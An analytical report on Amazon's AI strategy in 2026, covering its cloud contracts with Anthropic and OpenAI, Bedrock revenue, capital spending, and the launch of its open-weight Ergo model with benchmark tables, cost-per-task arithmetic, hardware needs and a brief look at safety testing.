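Anthropic's cloud contract commits it to pay AWS at least $110 billion over ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about $11 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's current annual sales. At AWS's average operating margin of 39%, the contract would add a little over $4 billion a year to profit. The true figure is probably lower for now, since Jassy says AI margins are still improving.

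OpenAI's contract is larger than Anthropic's. It began at $38 billion in November 2025 and grew by $100 billion with the February investment, 3DTested reported. Together the two companies have promised AWS about $248 billion. AWS's backlog, work that customers have contracted for but not yet received, was $578 billion in October, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. If the backlog includes nearly all of both contracts, OpenAI and Anthropic account for around two-fifths of it.

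Those customers may not be able to pay if their growth stalls. Anthropic had revenue of about $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. It has also promised Google at least $121 billion for computing. Some of the money Amazon invests in Anthropic comes back to Amazon as payment for chips. The arrangement became safer for Amazon when Anthropic raised $81 billion in its public offering and another $26 billion by selling shares privately to its suppliers and other technology companies.

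### Selling the models through Bedrock

When a company buys Claude through its cloud account, the cloud provider keeps a fee. In 2025 customers bought about $2.16 billion of Claude through Amazon and Google, which kept roughly $351 million, or 16%. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* cites these figures from Reuters, which had seen Anthropic's confidential filing. The figures combine both providers, so they don't show Amazon's share.

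The business has grown quickly since. Lichtenberg cited Bloomberg's finding that Anthropic's fees to its cloud partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Sales through the clouds made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The share for the first nine months of 2026 was 44%, so it must have fallen below 44% in the third quarter. Anthropic may be getting better at reaching customers without Amazon's help.

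Claude has attracted more customers on Bedrock than Amazon's own models have. In April 2026, Amazon said more than 100,000 organisations were running Claude there, twice as many customers as Nova 2 had two months later.

OpenAI's newest models were missing from Bedrock until April. GPT-5.4 became available on 28 April, according to Belcourt, and GPT-5.5 was due within weeks. Customers who wanted those models no longer had a reason to open an account with another cloud provider. By October Amazon had added several GPT-6 models and was previewing a service, powered by OpenAI, for building agents. Under the February agreement, OpenAI will also help develop customised models for Amazon's consumer products, so Amazon is becoming a user of OpenAI's technology as well as a seller.

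Amazon (2026) reported in October that the number of tokens Bedrock processed had grown nearly 17-fold in a year, and that spending by Fortune 500 companies had grown nearly sevenfold. Millward reported that Jassy thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2. Bedrock can keep growing at that rate without a leading Amazon model, as long as other developers keep supplying theirs.

### The $220 billion

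Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital investments in 2026. It spent $128 billion in 2025 and had planned $200 billion for 2026 before raising the figure in July, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Most of the spending is for AI data centres, but it also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

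He told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which works out to about 2.25 million a year. Amazon had said in the spring that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, over half of them Trainium.

This spending has used up Amazon's spare cash. In the year to September, its operations brought in $168.3 billion, but it spent $42.4 billion more than that on property and equipment. A year earlier, it had $14.8 billion left over after such spending.

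Much of the capacity that the $220 billion pays for is for AWS customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the full sum is not the cost of catching up with those two companies. DeSantis put the cost of a frontier-scale model at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Amazon can afford to build its own models, since even a $5 billion programme would be little more than 2% of the year's capital spending.

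### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The government was concerned that users could get around one of Fable 5's security safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone. They returned on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026).

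The Next Web wrote that Jassy had "reportedly triggered" the crackdown, but the evidence for that is thin. Florida Statesman's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models* cites one unnamed person, who said Jassy was one of several technology leaders who discussed the risks with senior officials that week. He may have influenced the decision, but the account doesn't show that he caused it.

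Amazon's finances are evidence against the understandable suspicion that it was trying to hurt a competitor. Its Anthropic holdings were worth $190 billion at the end of that month, and Anthropic had already filed to go public. Amazon had far more to lose from a fall in Anthropic's value than it could have gained for Nova from two models being off the market for 19 days.

For those 19 days, no cloud company could offer either model. Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which limited the damage, but Amazon had no frontier model of its own to offer those who needed the very best.

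A model of its own would protect Amazon less well against another government order. Officials could restrict that model in the same way, and a more capable model would be more likely to worry them. They also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, according to Lawfare. Amazon's model would mainly help if an order covered only another company's model, or if a supplier chose to hold a model back.

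### The case for a frontier model of its own

Amazon can't count on its shares for influence over Anthropic, because they carry no vote and Anthropic's seven co-founders control the company. If Anthropic raised its prices or gave Google its new models first, Amazon would have to rely on its contracts and any threats it could make. Those threats would be more credible if Amazon had a good substitute for Claude.

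Amazon would also keep more of each sale. If a customer spends $1,000 on Claude through Bedrock, Amazon keeps a fee of about $160, at the 2025 average, and may earn a little more by renting Anthropic the chips that run the model. If the customer spends that $1,000 on an Amazon model, Amazon keeps all of it but pays the running costs. If those came to $500, Amazon would make $500, roughly three times the fee. But a weaker Amazon model has to be cheaper. If the customer would pay only $600 for it, Amazon would make $100, which is less than the fee.

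Jassy and DeSantis also want Amazon to design its models and chips together. It can do that more freely with its own model, since it can't tell Anthropic to build Claude around Trainium.

Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, that Amazon's models fit its old habit of making its own versions of products it also sells for others. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thinks Amazon has chosen to compete on cost and efficiency. Neither strategy requires Amazon to have the best model, just as a shop's own brand can be profitable without being better than a famous one.

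### The case against

Six firms that use AWS or advise companies that do told The Information that they and their clients were satisfied with Bedrock's existing models, including Anthropic's. Some were indifferent to the news that OpenAI's models were coming too. The sample is small, but these answers are a reason to doubt that Amazon needs a frontier model of its own. The firms also praised cheap options such as Amazon's Nova, so their answers don't imply that Amazon could do without its own models entirely.

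Investors have worried more about Amazon's spending. Its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it published its October results, partly because of how much cash it was using. They objected to the spending on data centres, and cancelling Amazon's own models would save only a small part of that.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its cloud partners can see its pricing, might put their own computing needs first, and could use what they learn about its operations to improve competing models. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these deals when she ran the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. A stronger Amazon model would make these conflicts worse. Anthropic might respond by sending more of its business to Google or selling more directly to customers.

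Anthropic has so far worked with its rivals because it needs their chips and customers. Google's Gemini models compete much more closely with Claude than Amazon's Nova has, yet Anthropic has promised Google more money than it has promised Amazon. As long as computing power is scarce, Amazon can probably build a better model without losing Anthropic's business.

Amazon can make money from AI without a frontier model. A cheap, capable model of its own could improve its margins on routine work. But it would give Amazon much less bargaining power over the hardest jobs, where customers would still want Claude or GPT and Amazon would have nothing comparable to offer.

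## Ergo, the first model from the new effort

On nearly all of Amazon's published tests, Ergo does better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the best models on sale when DeSantis gave his interview in June 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models by the time Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and Ergo is far behind those on the hardest tests. At the launch, DeSantis described Ergo as "not quite as good as the latest generation closed weight models" from the two companies, according to an article in The Register that Gupta cites.

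### How Ergo chooses which weights to use

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them, or 5%, for each token. Most of its weights are in blocks called experts, and a router picks eight out of 256 experts for each token.

In the standard version of this design, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, *x*, which it revises at every layer. The router compares *x* with a learned list for each expert. This gives 256 scores, and the router keeps the eight experts with the highest. The layer's output is

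*y = S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)*

where *S* is a shared expert that processes every token, *E₁* to *E₈* are the chosen experts, and each *g* is a weight that depends on that expert's score. The other 248 experts do nothing for that token. The next such layer has its own router and experts, so it makes a fresh choice. There are about 410 trillion ways to pick eight experts from 256.

The router and the experts learn together during training, and engineers don't assign the experts subjects to specialise in. If the router favoured a few experts early on, those would improve fastest and attract still more tokens, so developers usually add a correction that distributes tokens more evenly.

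The nine experts that process a token make up 3.5% of all the experts, but Ergo uses 5% of its weights per token. The other active weights are in parts that every token passes through, such as the attention layers. If all the experts are the same size, those parts have about 17 billion parameters and the nine experts have about 38 billion.

The number of active parameters helps estimate a model's running costs but is a poor guide to its quality. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also has 55 billion active parameters, out of 550 billion, and picks 22 of 512 experts for each token, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. In Amazon's main coding test, Nemotron passed 4.1% of the tasks and Ergo passed 65.4%.

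Ergo can take in 1,048,576 tokens at once, enough for several long books or a large body of code, and can write up to 128,000. According to TrustList, it handles only text, so it can't read a screenshot or a diagram. A customer who used Nova Pro to process images or video still needs a model other than Ergo for that.

*Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* (Paul, 2026) reports that Amazon pre-trained Ergo on large clusters of GPUs and used Trainium for part of the post-training. Amazon therefore doesn't seem to have trained the base model on its own chips, which weakens the case that they have already helped it catch up. Amazon estimates that the base model is nearly 20 times as efficient as Kimi K2's for code and about six times as efficient for documents. That is a large improvement, but Kimi K2 dates from 2025 and its maker, Moonshot AI, has released better models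 since, so the comparison doesn't show that Amazon trains models more efficiently than its current rivals.

### Price and licence

On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Nova 2 Pro cost $1.25 and $10, so Amazon has cut its output price by 70% while offering a much better model for coding.

For agents, a third price may matter more, the one for input that Bedrock has already processed and stored, because an agent resends most of its session to the model at every step. Bedrock charges only $0.03 per million tokens for this input. A request with 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, the median in the AgentX benchmark, would cost about 14 cents if all the input were new and 0.6 cents if all of it were stored. Most real requests fall in between.

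The weights are free to download under Amazon's own licence, not a standard open-source one. Users can run, modify and redistribute Ergo, including in commercial products, if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. A further condition reportedly applies to companies that host Ergo for others and have revenue above $20 million. This would mostly affect cloud companies that compete with Bedrock. It wouldn't affect a bank or retailer that ran Ergo for its own staff.

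Other companies soon began selling access to Ergo anyway. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-tracking site ModelIndex.ai, listed nine providers on 3 December. The cheapest charged $0.90 and $2.70, 10% less than Amazon. Slashdot had quoted early doubts from TechCrunch about running Ergo outside AWS. These evidently didn't apply to specialist hosting companies, though they may still apply to ordinary businesses.

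Fried points out that Amazon can give Ergo away and still make money by running it, which a company that only makes models can't do. Competition from other companies that host Ergo limits how much Amazon can charge, but AWS could also profit by renting computers to those companies.

### Amazon's test results

Amazon published results for 12 tests. The first three in the table make up FMR-Bench, an internal set of tasks from Amazon's businesses, which range from retail to chip design. Amazon kept the data for these tasks out of Ergo's training. The other nine tests are public.

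| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | 65.4 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 44.9 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| Code Quality | 32.1 | 28.1 | 22.4 | 45.2 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 58.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
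| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | 10.1 | 54.8 | 68.8 | 63.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 6.3 | 67.9 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| FrontierML | 24.5 | 29.6 | 6.4 | 42.9 | 57.5 | 53.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 47.3 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| GDPval-AA | 86.2 | 89.0 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| Briefcase-AA (Elo rating) | 1615 | 1672 | 1135 | 1570 | 1797 | 1783 |

AI SWE, the main FMR-Bench test, measures the pass rate on software engineering tasks. Ultra Long Horizon measures the pass rate on very long ones. Code Quality scores the work against a list of criteria, so a program that runs correctly can still lose marks.

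DeepSWE and FrontierSWE also test software engineering, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests command-line work. ProgramBench counts the tasks a model solves completely or almost completely. In Terminal-Bench Science, an agent does scientific research tasks on a computer and passes a task only if its work passes every check. FrontierML covers machine learning. The last three tests cover professional work. AutomationBench-AA tests the automation of business processes, and in Briefcase-AA and GDPval-AA, models produce office work.

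Amazon itself ran Ergo on 10 of the 12 tests. The AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA results come from independent leaderboards, as do some of the rival models' scores on other tests. Amazon doesn't seem to have understated its rivals' abilities. On Terminal-Bench Science, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 63% for GPT-6 Astra, 59% for Opus 5.5 and 34% for Kimi, all slightly below the scores Amazon reported.

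Amazon left Google's models out of its table. One of them, Gemini 4 Argon, led AutomationBench-AA in October with 78%, more than any model in the table. The omission matters because AutomationBench-AA is one of only two tests on which Ergo beat both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

In its announcement, Amazon calls Ergo "in the mix with the frontier" on AI SWE. That overstates its performance, because Ergo failed 34.6% of the tasks, more than twice Opus 5.5's 14.7%. Ergo compares better with the previous generation, beating GPT-5.5 on all 12 tests and Opus 4.8 on 11. If Amazon had released it in June, Ergo would have had a good claim to be at the frontier for coding.

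### DeepSWE and the harder tests

Ergo did best against the leaders on DeepSWE, where it beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by three points. It trailed them by 40 and 47 points on Terminal-Bench Science. *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) notes that Ergo's results also vary within software engineering, where it won on DeepSWE but lost 31.5 to 62.3 on FrontierSWE.

The DeepSWE result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test no longer separates strong models well. OpenAI's score rose only two points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, while its score on Terminal-Bench Science rose from 6.3% to 67.9%. A buyer therefore can't learn much from a three-point difference on DeepSWE.

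GDPval-AA has the same problem. The scores in the table run only from 83.3 to 90.8, and Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, scores below Ergo. Paul wrote that Ergo had the best score of any open-weight model on this test, but Amazon's own table puts it sixth of eight.

The gaps are widest on tests with long or difficult tasks, where DeSantis had said in June that Amazon's models fell short. Ergo has also improved on those tasks. It scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5.5 on Ultra Long Horizon and more than three times as high on Terminal-Bench Science. But the leaders improved by more, and Fable 5.2 completes about 3.5 times as many very long tasks as Ergo.

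### Why Ergo beats Kimi only on Amazon's tests

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests. It led by 0.6 points on ProgramBench, by less than six points on four others, and by 17 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 14 on Terminal-Bench Science. Ergo's leads on Amazon's tests ranged from four to seven points.

Amazon says that held-out tasks are the most objective measure of how Ergo will do on customers' problems. There is good reason to think so, because a public test's questions or answers can end up in a model's training data, and developers can choose training tasks that resemble a well-known test. Either would raise the public scores without making the model much better at anything else.

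Something like this may have helped Kimi. It has the highest DeepSWE score in Amazon's table, above every closed model, yet it passed only 58.6% of the tasks on AI SWE, where Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. But Ergo also scores higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE and 20 points lower on AI SWE. If public tests overstate Kimi's ability, they probably overstate Ergo's too.

A private test that neither company wrote is a better way to compare the models. In October, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, 60% of which relies on private questions or answers. Kimi still beats Ergo on the Index by nine points, according to The Register's figures. Leaked answers therefore can't explain most of Kimi's lead.

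FMR-Bench probably favours Ergo, since Amazon may have trained the model on similar work. Amazon also ran all the tests itself, and the software tools and time limits it chose may suit Ergo, which it was developing at the time. Most likely, Kimi is the better model in general, and Ergo is about as good, or slightly better, at the sort of software work Amazon does.

### Independent scores and the time lag

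Gupta writes that The Register reported Intelligence Index scores of 38 for Ergo and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis published its own article on version 5 of the Index on 27 October, before Ergo existed, so only the Kimi score can be checked against it. Kimi's score there is 46, which is close enough to suggest that the reported figures are right and that a small update to the Index explains the extra point.

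On that version, Opus 5.5 led with 58, GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Gemini 4 Argon had 50. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model and the cheapest in its current range, had 36. Ergo is thus 20 points behind Opus and just ahead of Haiku. It does better against other open-weight models. The best that anyone could download in October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, though Moonshot hadn't yet released Kimi's weights.

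The Index is a hard test for a model like Ergo. Science makes up a quarter of it, and general knowledge and reasoning make up another quarter. AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests Ergo does best on, counts for only 5%. A company that wants a coding agent could reasonably give more weight to the coding results, but a frontier model has to be good at most of the areas the Index covers.

Another independent ranking, the Agent Arena Index, compares models on agent tasks. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo came fourth among open models and 32nd overall, so 28 closed entries ranked above it.

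Ergo's time lag is harder to estimate than Nova's was because none of these sources gives a dated series of scores, but Amazon's table allows a rough range. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the strongest models on sale at the end of May 2026, both scored below Ergo on AI SWE. GPT-6 Astra scored well above it, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates its tests of that model to 3 September. Some leading model must therefore have first matched Ergo's score between those dates, which puts Ergo three to six months behind.

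The same reasoning gives the same range for eight of the 12 tests, including Terminal-Bench Science. Ergo's score on that test is less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's, but the leaders' scores rose from 9% to 68% so quickly that this gap may represent only a few months. The lag is probably in the upper half of the range, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Opus 5 in July, and either may have passed Ergo's scores before GPT-6 Astra did.

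Nova 2 Pro was about 14 months behind in June, so Amazon seems to have closed most of the gap. But Nova's estimate comes from a broad independent index, while Ergo's comes from a table Amazon compiled of mostly coding tests, which it designed Ergo to do well on. Ergo's lag might be longer on a broad index.

### What a finished task costs

On AI SWE, Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task and Kimi cost $1.58. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) put Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's, which would make Opus about $14.10 per task. A model that fails more often wastes more of that money, so a fairer comparison divides the cost of an attempt, *c*, by the pass rate, *p*:

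*cost per success = c / p*

| Model | Cost per attempt | Pass rate | Cost per success | Unfinished tasks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | $1.41 | 65.4% | $2.16 | 346 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $1.58 | 58.6% | $2.70 | 414 |
| Opus 5.5 | about $14.10 | 85.3% | about $16.50 | 147 |

Amazon advertises Ergo as about 10% cheaper than Kimi, but it is 20% cheaper per success. Opus 5.5 costs nearly eight times as much as Ergo.

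The $2.16 is an average over many different tasks, with one attempt at each. A company that gave Ergo 1,000 tasks would pay $1,410 and get about 654 of them done. $2.16 is the expected price of completing any particular task only if the company can keep retrying and every retry has the same 65.4% chance of success. The assumption of equal chances is optimistic, because a model will fail some tasks every time.

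The formula also leaves out the cost of telling a success from a failure. If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of *h*, the cost per success becomes *(c + h) / p*. Ergo and Opus 5.5 then cost the same per success when *h* is about $40, which is 24 minutes of work for an engineer who costs $100 an hour. Ergo is cheaper only if checks take less time than that. The comparison favours Opus more on very long tasks, where Ergo passes 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. If Opus still cost ten times as much per attempt, it would become cheaper per success once a check cost about four times as much as running Ergo, compared with about 29 times on AI SWE. Long tasks also tend to produce more work to check.

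A company with reliable automatic tests could try Ergo first and pass only the failures to Opus 5.5. This would cost an average of about $6.30 per task instead of $14.10, and it should finish at least as many tasks as using Opus alone. The saving would be smaller if the tasks that Ergo fails are also the most expensive to run on Opus, which seems likely.

Opus 5.5 is also an expensive comparison. On the Intelligence Index, it costs $10.04 per task at its highest effort setting. At its lowest, it costs $0.98 and scores 35, three points below Ergo. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 and costs $1.27 per task. These costs are for a different set of tasks, so they can't be compared directly with Ergo's $1.41. But they suggest that a customer who wants cheap AI and doesn't need to download the weights can get a much more capable closed model for a similar price.

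### Reactions to the launch

In a GeekWire interview that Gupta quotes, Matt Wood of AWS said there "really isn't a competitive, viable U.S. based open weights model". AWS said its customers had asked for one, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Fried describes a wide range of American open-weight models from Nvidia, Meta and several startups, so Wood's claim depends on what counts as "competitive".

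Amazon's tests support Wood's claim much more strongly than the Agent Arena Index does. On AI SWE, the next-best American open-weight model in Amazon's tests was Inkling 2 Small, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, with 51.3%, and no other passed 30%. On the Agent Arena Index, Ergo leads Inkling by only four points, 1,108 to 1,104, and EconoTimes says Inkling is stronger in general chat. Ergo may be the best American open-weight model for agents, but customers already had an alternative nearly as good on that index.

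Analysts saw the launch as a modest success. Mike Gualtieri of Forrester told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thought Amazon had realised it "had to take a step backwards to take more steps forwards". Amazon did give up most of a broad family of models in 2026 for one that handles only text. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) compared the strategy to Microsoft's, saying Amazon isn't outdoing OpenAI or Anthropic but wants models of its own that are good enough for its needs and its customers'.

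Consultants who install AI for other companies were interested mainly in cost. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes them as exploring whether smaller models that customers can adapt would help control spending. Ergo doesn't fit that description well because it has 1.1 trillion parameters. LeMagIT expects its size to make it difficult to run on a company's own premises.

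The memory requirements confirm this. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.13 terabytes of GPU memory. The 4-bit version of Ergo fits, with room left for users' sessions, but the more precise 8-bit version, at 1.17 terabytes, does not. The full 16-bit version, at 2.22 terabytes, would need several such servers.

Few companies would save money by running Ergo themselves. One such server costs roughly $450,000, and electricity and staff would add to that. At Amazon's reported cost, the same $450,000 would instead pay for Ergo to attempt about 320,000 tasks like those in AI SWE, or more than 290 a day for three years.

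### Safety testing

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets out how the company will identify, assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. It defines critical thresholds for dangerous abilities, and if a model crosses one, Amazon must add safeguards or pause its deployment. Amazon published detailed evaluations of Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite against these thresholds, covering abilities such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and automating AI research. Outside reviewers, including METR, checked some of the results.

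Searches in early December 2026 found no comparable report for Ergo. Amazon may still have published safety results in the documentation that comes with the weights, and the searches can't show how much testing it did privately.

The results matter more for Ergo than they did for Nova because Amazon can't fully withdraw Ergo. When the US government objected to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Amazon could remove Ergo from Bedrock, but it couldn't delete downloaded copies or monitor how people use them. Anyone with enough computing power can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. The acceptable-use policy gives Amazon grounds to sue a company that breaks it, but that is unlikely to deter a criminal who uses Ergo to look for security holes.

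Releasing Ergo's weights may add little danger, because Ergo is well behind the best closed models and people could already download capable Chinese models. But Ergo scored higher on AI SWE than every other open-weight model Amazon tested, and the skills needed to repair software overlap with those needed to attack it. Outside researchers can now download Ergo and test it, but if they find a dangerous ability, other people will already have the weights.
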